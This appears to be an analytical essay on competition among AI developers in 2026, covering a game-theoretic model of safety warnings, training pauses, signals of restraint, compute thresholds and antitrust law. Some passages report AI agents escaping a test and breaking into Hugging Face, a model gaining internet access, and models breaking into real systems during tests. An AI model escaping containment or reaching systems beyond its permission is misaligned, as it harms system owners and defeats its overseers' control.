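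Later models also came too soon for the warning to have affected plans to train them. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after the warning, far too little time to plan and train a frontier model. On 7 May it began a limited preview of a specialised version for cyber defenders, described in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 performed nearly as well as Mythos Preview in security tests.

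A common cause explains this well. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* points out that the dangerous abilities came from general improvements, not special training in hacking. Any developer whose models were getting better at programming would therefore reach them at about the same time. OpenAI had predicted in February that several providers would soon offer models that were good at this work.

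Ding adds that giving defenders more access is different from speeding up research. Even if the warning prompted the April expansion, that expansion provides little evidence about whether OpenAI trained its next model any sooner.

### How a safety warning could speed up a rival

Ding's model isolates one way a warning could have this effect. A laboratory tests an unreleased model and may find proof of a hazard. It can show the public this proof without revealing how far its research has progressed. If it publishes a warning, defenders reduce the danger, and a rival decides whether to keep its planned pace or speed up. In Ding's model, an "advanced" laboratory has reached a technical milestone, but the rival still has a chance to catch up.

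| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Ding's example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Probability that the test finds a hazard | 0.2 |
| *q* | Probability that the laboratory is advanced if it finds one | 0.7 |
| *q*₀ | Probability that it is advanced if it finds none | 0.1 |
| *v*_H | Rival's gain from speeding up if the laboratory is advanced | 10 |
| *v*_L | Rival's gain from speeding up if it is not | 0 |
| *c* | Rival's basic cost of speeding up | 3 |
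| *h* | Rival's extra risk cost once it knows of the hazard | 3 |
| *b* | Laboratory's return from warning | 4 or 7 |
| *k* | Laboratory's cost of preparing the warning | Anywhere from 0 to 12, all equally likely |
| *K*_H | Laboratory's loss if the rival speeds up and the laboratory is advanced | 3 |
| *K*_L | The same loss if the laboratory is not advanced | 1 |

Suppose that after a warning, the rival thinks the laboratory is advanced with probability *m*. Its expected gain from speeding up is

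*m* × *v*_H + (1 − *m*) × *v*_L − *c* − *h*.

This is at least zero when

*m* ≥ *u* = (*c* + *h* − *v*_L) / (*v*_H − *v*_L).

With the values in the table, *u* = (3 + 3 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.6, so the rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the laboratory is advanced. Proof of a hazard makes speeding up less attractive by adding *h* to its cost. But hazards turn up more often in advanced projects, so the proof also suggests that the laboratory is advanced, which makes speeding up more attractive.

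Before any news, the chance that the laboratory is advanced is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. The rival's expected gain from speeding up is then 0.22 × 10 − 3 − 0.2 × 3 = −1.4, so it keeps to its plan. If the law required every laboratory to publish every hazard, a report would raise the chance to 0.7 and the gain to 0.7 × 10 − 6 = +1, so the rival would always speed up after one.

### Why advanced laboratories keep quiet more often

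When warnings are voluntary, the rival also has to consider who chooses to give them. If it speeds up after a fraction *x* of warnings, a laboratory with proof of a hazard expects to gain *b* − *k* − *K* × *x* by publishing, where *K* is *K*_H or *K*_L. It therefore publishes if

*k* ≤ *b* − *K* × *x*.

Because *K*_H is larger than *K*_L, an advanced laboratory will issue the warning only if preparing it costs less. The laboratory has a valuable lead that the rival might take away.

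Take a return of 4. If the rival never sped up, both kinds of laboratory would publish equally often, and a warning would mean a 70% chance that the sender was advanced. The rival should then speed up. If it always sped up, advanced laboratories would publish only when the cost was at most 4 − 3 = 1, and the others when it was at most 4 − 1 = 3. Costs are spread evenly from 0 to 12, so 1/12 of the advanced laboratories with a hazard would publish and 3/12 of the others. The chance that a sender was advanced would be

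(0.7 × 1/12) / (0.7 × 1/12 + 0.3 × 3/12) ≈ 44%,

which is below 60%, so the rival should not speed up after all.

Only a value of *x* in between is stable. It has to make the chance exactly 60%, so that the rival is indifferent:

0.7 × (4 − 3*x*) / [0.7 × (4 − 3*x*) + 0.3 × (4 − *x*)] = 0.6.

The solution is *x* ≈ 0.6061, so the rival speeds up after 60.61% of warnings. If two laboratories have the same evidence of the same danger and each would have to spend 3 on a warning, the one that is not advanced publishes the warning, because its limit is about 3.39, and the advanced one stays silent, because its limit is about 2.18.

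No real company decides its research schedule by lottery, but Ding shows that the result is much the same if rivals' costs of speeding up differ and outsiders can't observe them. Rivals with low costs then speed up after a warning, and the rest do not.

### When rewards for warning increase the danger

In Ding's example, the precautions that follow a warning reduce the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, but if a rival speeds up after the warning, that chance rises by 4 points. With a return of 4, the rival speeds up with probability 0.6061, so each warning lowers the risk by about 0.58 points on average (0.6061 × 4 − 3 ≈ −0.58). With a return of 7, the rival always speeds up, so each warning raises the risk by 1 point (4 − 3).

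| | Return of 4 | Return of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that publish a hazard they find | 18.18% | 33.33% |
| Other laboratories that publish a hazard they find | 28.28% | 50.00% |
| Chance that a sender is advanced | 60.00% | 60.87% |
| Warnings after which the rival speeds up | 60.61% | 100% |
| Change in accident risk over all projects, in percentage points | −0.0244 | +0.0767 |

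The overall changes are small because few projects produce a warning. Without warnings, the accident risk in the example is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. Warnings reduce this risk most when the return is about 2.5 and stop reducing it when the return reaches 4.95.

The share of advanced senders hardly changes between the two columns. A higher return brings in more advanced laboratories, but the rival then speeds up more often, which deters some of them. A regulator that checked only whether published warnings were accurate, or how advanced their senders were, could miss that a subsidy had made the race faster.

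The source of the return matters more than its size. If a laboratory's only gain from warning is a lower chance of an accident that would also hurt it, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk. The laboratory knows that its rival may speed up and make the accident more likely, so it publishes only when the precautions reduce the risk by more than that. A laboratory that receives outside rewards may publish even when the warning raises the risk. In the example, the laboratory would lose 25 in an accident, so lowering the chance of one by 3 percentage points is worth only 0.75 to it. The other 3.25 of its return of 4 comes from something else, such as a subsidy or good publicity.

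In these terms, Altman was claiming that Anthropic's outside reward was large. If he was right, the Mythos warning could have been accurate and still have raised the total risk. Nobody outside Anthropic can measure the reward, and the company also paid for the credits and gave up sales. Ding's guarantee can also fail without any marketing, because a laboratory may count harm to its own customers and ignore harm to everyone else.

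There is also a danger if the return is no more than *K*_L. Every laboratory may stay silent because it expects its rival to treat any warning as proof of an advanced project. Ding argues that this silence is unstable because the less advanced laboratories have the most to gain from breaking it, and a rival that understood this would not speed up in response to a warning.

### Confidential reports

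A laboratory could instead tell defenders about a hazard confidentially, so that the rival doesn't find out. Ding adds this option to the example with a return of 4. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders, so it reduces the accident risk by 2 points instead of 3, and the laboratory's return falls to 3.75.

An advanced laboratory gives up 0.25 by reporting confidentially, while the damage from a public warning is 3 × *x*, where *x* is the share of public warnings after which the rival speeds up. If *x* were above 0.25 / 3 = 8.33%, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially. Public warnings would then come only from laboratories with little progress to chase, and the rival would have no reason to speed up. So *x* settles at 8.33%, down from 60.61%.

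As a result, more laboratories report hazards. About 31% of advanced laboratories with a hazard now report it, a third of them confidentially. About 33% of other laboratories with a hazard also report it, all publicly. The reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, from 0.0244 to 0.1593 percentage points. Most of the improvement comes from public warnings, which are now safer to give because advanced laboratories can report confidentially instead. Ding also suggests that an oversight body could keep confidential records of all hazard tests, including unpublished ones, which would reveal which laboratories stay silent.

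Anthropic published the general warning but sent details of unrepaired flaws privately to the people who could fix them. Ding's channel works this well only if the rival learns nothing, and Anthropic probably could not have kept the whole programme secret, because more than 50 organisations, including Google, had access to the model.

### An unbeatable lead, and other assumptions

An insurmountable lead would discourage the rival, which in Ding's model means that *v*_H is smaller than *v*_L. Suppose *v*_H is 2 and *v*_L is 8, with the costs unchanged. The rival's gain from speeding up after a warning is 2*m* + 8(1 − *m*) − 6 = 2 − 6*m*, so it speeds up only if it thinks the chance that the laboratory is advanced is below one third. Advanced laboratories would then have a reason to want the rival to hear their warnings, as firms in Kocourek's patent race sometimes do.

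GPT-5.5 nearly closed Anthropic's lead in cybersecurity within a month. *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (Axios, 2026) reports that in June an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, while the newer Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. OpenAI's researchers knew how good their own unreleased models were, so they could probably have told in April that they were close to matching Anthropic.

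Other assumptions fit the Mythos case less well. In Ding's model, a warning proves only that the hazard exists, but Anthropic published benchmark results alongside its warning. OpenAI therefore had direct evidence of Anthropic's progress and did not have to infer it from the decision to warn. Ding acknowledges this difference, which matters a great deal because the rival in the model holds back out of doubt about which developers give warnings.

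The extra cost *h* is also questionable. A tool that finds flaws in software is dangerous, but defenders will pay for it, so proving the danger also shows that the tool would sell. Suppose the warning raises the rival's gain from acting early by 3, whether or not the laboratory is advanced. This cancels *h* and reduces *u* from 0.6 to 0.3. With a return of 4, the chance that a sender is advanced is still about 44% even if the rival always speeds up, which is now high enough to make speeding up worthwhile every time. The model may therefore understate how strongly a rival would respond to a warning about a capability it could sell.

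Ding's model also assumes a single rival that can change pace at will. Because data centres take so long to build, a real warning can affect a company's next few months of research much more easily than it can affect how much the company invests. Ding chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the 60.61% is not an estimate of how OpenAI behaves.

### The Navier–Stokes rumour

Ding cites OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem as an example of a quick response to news of progress. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September 2026 that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize for each. It began testing a new internal model on all the open problems. The model's agents, copies that work together and use tools, soon solved a related question about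 the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 had a proof that a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit.

OpenAI says it began the effort because of the rumours and the sudden improvement in its own model, which had been in training since 28 August. The company would probably have tried the model on famous problems soon anyway, so the rumours may have brought the work forward by only days or weeks.

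The response was also cheap. The agents produced about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems, which would cost $37.5 million at Anthropic's Mythos Preview price of $125 per million output tokens. That is about 0.1% of what the Abilene data centre cost to build.

The rumour was wrong about which problem had been solved. OpenAI later learned that it concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, who had solved a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI believed they had solved Navier–Stokes until it contacted them after finishing its own proof. A report that others had already solved the problem should have discouraged a company that only wanted to be first. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize and wanted to show how far its models had come, and a second proof would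 still have been valuable for that purpose.

Buckmaster disputes OpenAI's account. He told Scientific American that OpenAI apparently already had a team working on the problem, and alleged that it turned to versions with an outside force, which other researchers had often ignored, after learning of the pair's work. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the company denied all the allegations. OpenAI says that it assigned agents to every version of the problem, that neither the agents nor its researchers saw the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. It accepts that the pair were first on the Euler problem with a force. It also says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. Axios' *OpenAI's historic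 math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats the dispute as a test of whether scientists can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished work.

The disagreement affects what can be concluded about competition from the episode. If OpenAI heard only that somebody had solved a famous problem, the rumour encouraged it by suggesting that AI could now solve such problems. If OpenAI also heard which approach had worked, it learned part of the method, which would have saved it far more effort. If a team was already at work, as Buckmaster believes, the news redirected a project instead of starting one. The public accounts do not establish which of these happened.

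In any of these versions, the rumour was not a deliberate signal, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet announced their result. The episode also suggests that confidential reports may leak. News of a result obtained by two people reached a competitor before they could publish it, and a programme for defenders requires telling many more people.

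## Calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026 the developers that were competing hardest also began to talk about slowing down, and two of them briefly slowed. Competitors should judge such statements by what they commit the speaker to. A company that stops a training run gives something up whatever its rivals do. A company that offers to stop if others stop gives up nothing until they accept, and one that asks a government to arrange a slowdown may never have to take part in one.

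| Date in 2026 | Who | What they did or said | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei | Favoured a slower pace if others joined | Conditional offer |
| 24 February | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause alone | Withdrawn promise |
| 4 June | Anthropic | Called for a shared, verifiable way to pause | Conditional offer |
| From 20 July | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks | Unconditional act |
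| 28 July | Over 1,200 employees of several developers | Signed "Pacing the Frontier" | Request to the US government |
| August | Anthropic | Paused some riskier training for several weeks | Unconditional act |
| 6 September | Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI | Published "An Alien Mind" | Request to governments, with a loose promise |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI | Paused work on its most capable models | Unconditional act |
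| 22 November | Pachocki | Proposed common limits for developers | Conditional offer |

### From Davos to the July letter

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spoke with Amodei at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January. Amodei warned that something could go wrong if everyone raced too fast to put guardrails in place. He named competition with China as the obstacle to slowing down, and thought that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, he and Hassabis could work out the rest. Hassabis also wanted a slower pace, and told Bloomberg that week that he would support a pause if every company and country joined. A rival could learn little from either offer, because the conditions were so unlikely to be met that someone with no intention of slowing down could have said the same.

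A month later Anthropic dropped the industry's best-known promise of restraint, a 2023 commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains why. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would no longer be able to do safety research. The old policy had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached the next level.

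Anthropic's old policy promised strict safeguards, but a footnote had always let the company lower them if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. Competitors that had expected Anthropic to stop at some point now had less reason to expect it. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, so well-informed competitors probably learned little. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) treated the change as part of a wider loosening under competitive pressure.

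By June, two months after Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview, the company's co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, had called for a way for all developers to slow down or stop if AI began to improve itself faster than society could cope. They were concerned that without coordination, a slowdown would let the "least cautious" developers catch up (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). They wanted each developer to be able to check that its rivals had stopped. Felstead (2026) pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent an agreement to pause.

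On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of AI developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, signed. Their companies endorsed the statement within hours, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

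AI developers were waiting for the federal government to act, but on 3 September *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) urged them to negotiate a shared pace among themselves immediately and let third parties verify it, because governments would probably be too slow. Five days later, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause on the grounds that China would not join one.

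### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI had already stopped some of its training when the July statement appeared. Its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service that its models used during training. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release.

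On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerous enough at hacking to reach the "critical" level of its safety framework. The framework committed OpenAI to pause development at that level, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had already completed a two-week pause and was still holding off on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning.

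The slowdown did not last long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the evidence about its hacking abilities emerged. On 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold, OpenAI had begun training the internal model that later solved the Navier–Stokes problem. It did not say whether this was the training run it had postponed.

Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) argued in *An Alien Mind* that no developer understood its models well enough to keep scaling safely at full speed for much longer. He promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which was unconditional but vague, since OpenAI would decide when holding back was needed. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common and asked governments to enforce shared safety standards. He also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards self-improving AI, because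 he saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

OpenAI paused again two weeks later. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it reported that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Both pauses followed failures inside OpenAI, and it resumed without waiting for any competitor to join.

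### The suspicion that leaders want to freeze their lead

An essay on the site Live in the Future argues that Anthropic, as the leading company, may gain from the pause it proposed in June. The essay notes that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $47 billion in May, well ahead of OpenAI's. Under a pause, Anthropic could have kept selling the best models while nobody was allowed to build better ones. The essay also estimates that a six-month pause would cost the leading developers over $60 billion in annual revenue. Much of that loss would have fallen on Anthropic, which was growing fastest, but the estimate is probably too high because developers could still find new customers for their existing models.

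People who distrust such calls often cite Elon Musk. He signed the March 2023 letter, which called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He had registered a new AI company in Nevada earlier that month, and he announced xAI in July. The company's first model came out in November and was weaker than GPT-4, so Musk could have complied with the letter without delaying the model.

Musk's case shows that a call to slow down can benefit the person making it, but he had no lead to preserve. Whether a slowdown helps leaders or followers depends on its form. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. If both stop all training for a year, the gap is still six months, and the leader has had the best model for an extra year. If they instead agree not to exceed a set capability level, the leader waits at the limit and the follower catches up within six months. The 2023 letter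 proposed a limit of the second kind, which suited Musk because he was behind.

In November, Pachocki also proposed limits on capability, which developers would adopt in common. They would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A company trying to preserve a lead would be unlikely to propose this unless it expected to meet the safety conditions long before its rivals.

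OpenAI's safety measures also set back its own work, which is hard to explain if it only wanted others to stop. It wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its extra monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitors (inference is the computation a model does when it runs). If OpenAI monitored a quarter of its compute, the monitoring would take the equivalent of 5% of the total, but it has not disclosed how much it monitors. In September it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). Customers had to wait until November for GPT-6.2.

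The pause barely reduced OpenAI's total use of chips. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports OpenAI's own figures for the week after the company restricted Astra. The number of chips working on Astra fell by 59.2%, but the number working on other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by about 2%.

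The July signatures are also some evidence against a plot by the leader, since they came from several competing companies. Statistics quoted by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, show how unevenly:

| Employer | Signatures by the evening of 28 July | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Many Meta employees also signed, but none from xAI did. Anthropic had the highest share. Its critics saw it as having the most to gain, but it also attracts people who worry about AI, so the high share fits sincerity at least as well as self-interest. In any case, the signatories risked little by signing, because they asked nothing of their own employers.

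Lobbying can be a better guide to what a company wants than its public statements. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, had accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation, and endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support. OpenAI may have changed its mind as its models improved, as Lehane claimed, or because opposing audits had become embarrassing. Its lobbying after public attention fades will be better evidence of its position than these endorsements.

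### What competitors did

Anthropic came closest to joining OpenAI. On 14 August it published a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's announcement four days later. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, disclosed that the company had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and had resumed most of it by then.

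Anthropic's pause was probably under way when it said in its risk report that it did not need one. The pause did not contradict the report, because it covered only some kinds of training. But a competitor that relied on the report would have thought Anthropic was moving faster than it was.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the July statement for both companies' pauses. The statement cannot have prompted OpenAI's pause, which began eight days earlier. Anthropic attributed its pause to incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. That pause lasted several weeks and was mostly over by 31 August, so it must have started before OpenAI's announcement of 18 August and cannot have been caused by it. OpenAI's example may have encouraged Anthropic to make its pause public.

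An earlier statement by OpenAI did affect Anthropic. OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and Anthropic says this prompted its own investigation. Nine days later Anthropic reported three incidents, and the pause followed. This is probably the clearest case in 2026 of one developer's public statement slowing another's training. But OpenAI was admitting a failure, and Anthropic responded because it found a similar problem in its own tests, not because it expected to earn less by competing.

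Anthropic continued to build stronger models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the company's charts show three unreleased models from August, September and November, and that the last is much stronger than Fable 5.2, its best public model. Google published its safety account of Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, less than two weeks after OpenAI's second pause, so it had presumably been training or testing the model during at least one of the pauses. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google attributed the model's strong results to more compute and organisational investment.

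Meta launched its Muse agent around the beginning of September and raised the low end of its spending forecast in October. By November, Musk was promising that Grok 5 would overtake Anthropic within months. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had reached frontier-level performance by early August. Moonshot had released a stronger version by December. None of these developers is known to have delayed a training run because of OpenAI's pause or at anyone's request.

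There is no sign that competitors sped up because of the pauses, and they had little time to do so. Two weeks is too short for a rival to order chips and put them to work, and OpenAI revealed the length of its first pause only after that pause had ended. The two pauses together lasted about 25 days. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese model was about three months behind the best public American ones. OpenAI would have lost more than a quarter of a lead that size if it had stopped all its work for 25 days, but it stopped only part of its work.

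### Secret progress and the temptation to cheat

If developers agreed to slow down, each would worry that another was secretly breaking the agreement. The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* implies that the threat of a response deters cheating less if rivals notice the cheating late.

Suppose the competition lasts 24 months. While two developers keep to the safe pace, each earns 10 a month, or 240 in total. A developer that secretly races earns 16 a month until its rival notices. Then both race, and each earns only 8 a month because a disaster is more likely. If the cheat's lead lasts, it also earns an extra 0.5 a month for every month of its head start. With a delay of *D* months, the cheat earns

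16*D* + (8 + 0.5*D*) × (24 − *D*).

| Months before the rival notices | Cheat's earnings if its lead disappears | Cheat's earnings if its lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 211.5 |
| 2 | 208 | 230 |
| 3 | 216 | 247.5 |
| 6 | 240 | 294 |

A developer does better by keeping the agreement than by cheating if its rival would notice within two months. If the rival would take three months to notice, cheating is better as long as the lead lasts. If the lead disappears as soon as the rival responds, the developer gains nothing by cheating unless the rival takes more than six months to notice.

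The delay could easily be this long in practice if developers learned about each other's models only at release. Anthropic's August model was still unreleased in early December. Developers can shorten the delay by reporting on models they use only internally. In its August risk report, Anthropic described an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the company's strongest model at the time (discussed in thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). But Anthropic's policy is to publish these reports only every three to six months, which would be too slow in the example.

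Outside inspectors could notice much sooner if a developer broke an agreement to slow down. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data. This would make an agreement easier to keep, but only if competitors did the same. Anthropic also says that its figures for AI-led research and compute would probably change if developers coordinated their pace, which suggests that it was not yet holding back as much as it would under an agreement.

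### Making restraint believable

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest compare the four kinds of costly signal introduced earlier as ways for a state to show that it is holding back on AI. The same categories fit the companies' actions, and show why competitors could reasonably doubt most of them:

| Kind of signal | Example from 2026 | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | OpenAI's promise to pause at the "critical" level | OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contained the promise |
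| Sunk costs | Research time that OpenAI and Anthropic lost during their pauses | The loss does not bind either company in future |
| Instalment costs | OpenAI's extra monitoring | OpenAI could stop paying without competitors noticing |
| Reducible costs | Chips that OpenAI took away from Astra | OpenAI put most of them to work on other models |

Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause shows how weakly a company can bind itself. Some people lost trust in the company, but it judged that falling behind would be worse. Patell and Guest identify the same problem for states. OpenAI's promise was more effective, since the company did restrict Astra when evidence of critical hacking ability appeared. But OpenAI was able to release the model within a month, which shows how much the effect of such a promise depends on its details.

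Sunk costs are also a weak signal because a developer that plans to race ahead while its rivals wait may gain more from being believed than one that really intends to hold back. Suppose being believed is worth 8 to the dishonest developer and 5 to the honest one. If both have to spend 6 to look sincere, only the dishonest developer will do it. No other amount would attract only honest developers, because the dishonest one would spend anything the honest one would. A signal works only if the dishonest developer loses more by sending it, as with outside inspection. If an honest developer would lose 1 in secrecy from inspection and a dishonest one would lose 9 because it would be caught, only the honest one will accept it.

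Anthropic, OpenAI and the state lawmakers all asked for outside checks. This made sense because embedded evaluators would turn restraint into an instalment cost that competitors could see, provided that a company could not dismiss them. Individual employees sometimes send stronger signals than their employers. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic rather than contribute to its race with OpenAI. Giving up his job was probably expensive, and if he had only wanted attention, he could have signed the July statement for free.

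### Why a promise about compute may mean little

A promise about compute would be the easiest to check, because chips and power stations are hard to hide. But in 2026 the compute used in a training run was a poor guide to what the model could do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) revealed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

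The word "most" matters because Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more, as a commenter pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an online discussion of what Kaplan's figures mean for international agreements.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a developer that promised never to use more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run could keep its promise and still build much stronger models. After one year, a run of that size would produce a model as capable as one trained with 6 × 10²⁶ operations today. To keep capability constant, the developer would have to lower its limit to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two.

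IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, thought a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss capable models, and that Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believed Anthropic trained its models more efficiently. The recommendation could put Anthropic at a disadvantage, but the claim of efficiency was also good publicity before it sold shares to the public.

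Pachocki's proposed limits would rely partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. This measure reflects better algorithms as well as extra compute. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning. That gap is serious because the training that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused over the summer was reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* likewise notes that developers now gain much of a model's ability after pretraining, which once took 90–99% of the training compute.

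Compute still affects a developer's overall pace. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test new ideas. A limit on total compute would therefore slow a company much more reliably than a limit on each training run. Anthropic had contracted for 15 gigawatts by October. On the assumptions used earlier, one gigawatt could run about 700,000 H100s, enough to complete 10²⁶ operations in about four days.

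## What competition and securities law say about such statements

A statement is cheap talk only if nobody can penalize the speaker for it. In the United States, securities law lets shareholders sue over false statements that cost them money. Antitrust law, which forbids agreements and tactics that suppress competition, lets regulators act against a company that asks its rivals to compete less. A company is more likely to lose a lawsuit over a false forecast than a true one, so securities law can make forecasts about training more believable. But a more precise offer to slow down carries more risk under antitrust law, and competitors have little reason to believe a vague one.

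### Invitations to collude

Valassis Communications printed the advertising booklets that came with newspapers. Its only competitor was News America. On a call with investors in July 2004, during a price war, Valassis's president announced a change of strategy. According to Hicks (2006), in *FTC Consent Order Involving A Public Invitation To Collude*, Valassis would stop trying to regain half the market, defend its existing customers, charge News America's customers more than the current price, and monitor its rival. The plan came with a threat, quoted by the law firm Cahill, that if News America kept pursuing Valassis's customers, "then we will go back to our previous strategy". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, noted that Valassis had also proposed a price of $6 a page per thousand booklets.

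The FTC's case against the truck-rental company U-Haul concerned a 2008 call with analysts. U-Haul's chairman, Edward Shoen, suggested that U-Haul would raise its rates and keep them up as long as its rival Budget did not take market share by undercutting them. According to the FTC, U-Haul would tolerate Budget's rates being 3–5% lower. U-Haul had also told its dealers to contact Budget and another competitor privately.

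Valassis settled in 2006 and U-Haul in 2010, so no court ruled on either case. *Statement of Chairman Leibowitz, Commissioner Kovacic, and Commissioner Rosch* (2010) explains that the FTC accused U-Haul of an unfair method of competition under Section 5 of the FTC Act, not a conspiracy under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. A conspiracy requires an agreement, but the FTC can challenge an invitation to collude even if the rival ignores it. If the rival accepts, the FTC refers the matter to the Justice Department for a criminal investigation.

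In these cases the agency relied on several features of the remarks:

- They concerned price or output.
- They gave terms that a rival could act on, including what would happen if it refused.
- The rival was likely to hear them.
- They went well beyond what companies normally tell investors.
- The speaker meant to bring about collusion. In Valassis's case, the FTC also alleged that the remarks had no legitimate business purpose.

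An ordinary spending forecast has few of these features. When Meta tells shareholders what it will spend, it asks nothing of Google.

### "We will slow down if they do"

Suppose an executive says on an investor call that the company would develop fewer models if its competitors did too. Developing fewer models would restrict output, and the condition is addressed to competitors. But the remark contains no date, amount or way of checking, and the executive can plausibly say it was meant for the public and governments. The FTC would probably have a weak case. The FTC would have a much stronger case, and Google would have more reason to believe the offer, if the executive had said, "We will train nothing above 10²⁶ operations until June if Google does the same, and start again the day it doesn't."

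The legal risk depends on what the company says and on whether anyone accepts:

| Statement or arrangement | Main antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| "We will wait six months, whatever others do" | Little, because the company asks for nothing in return |
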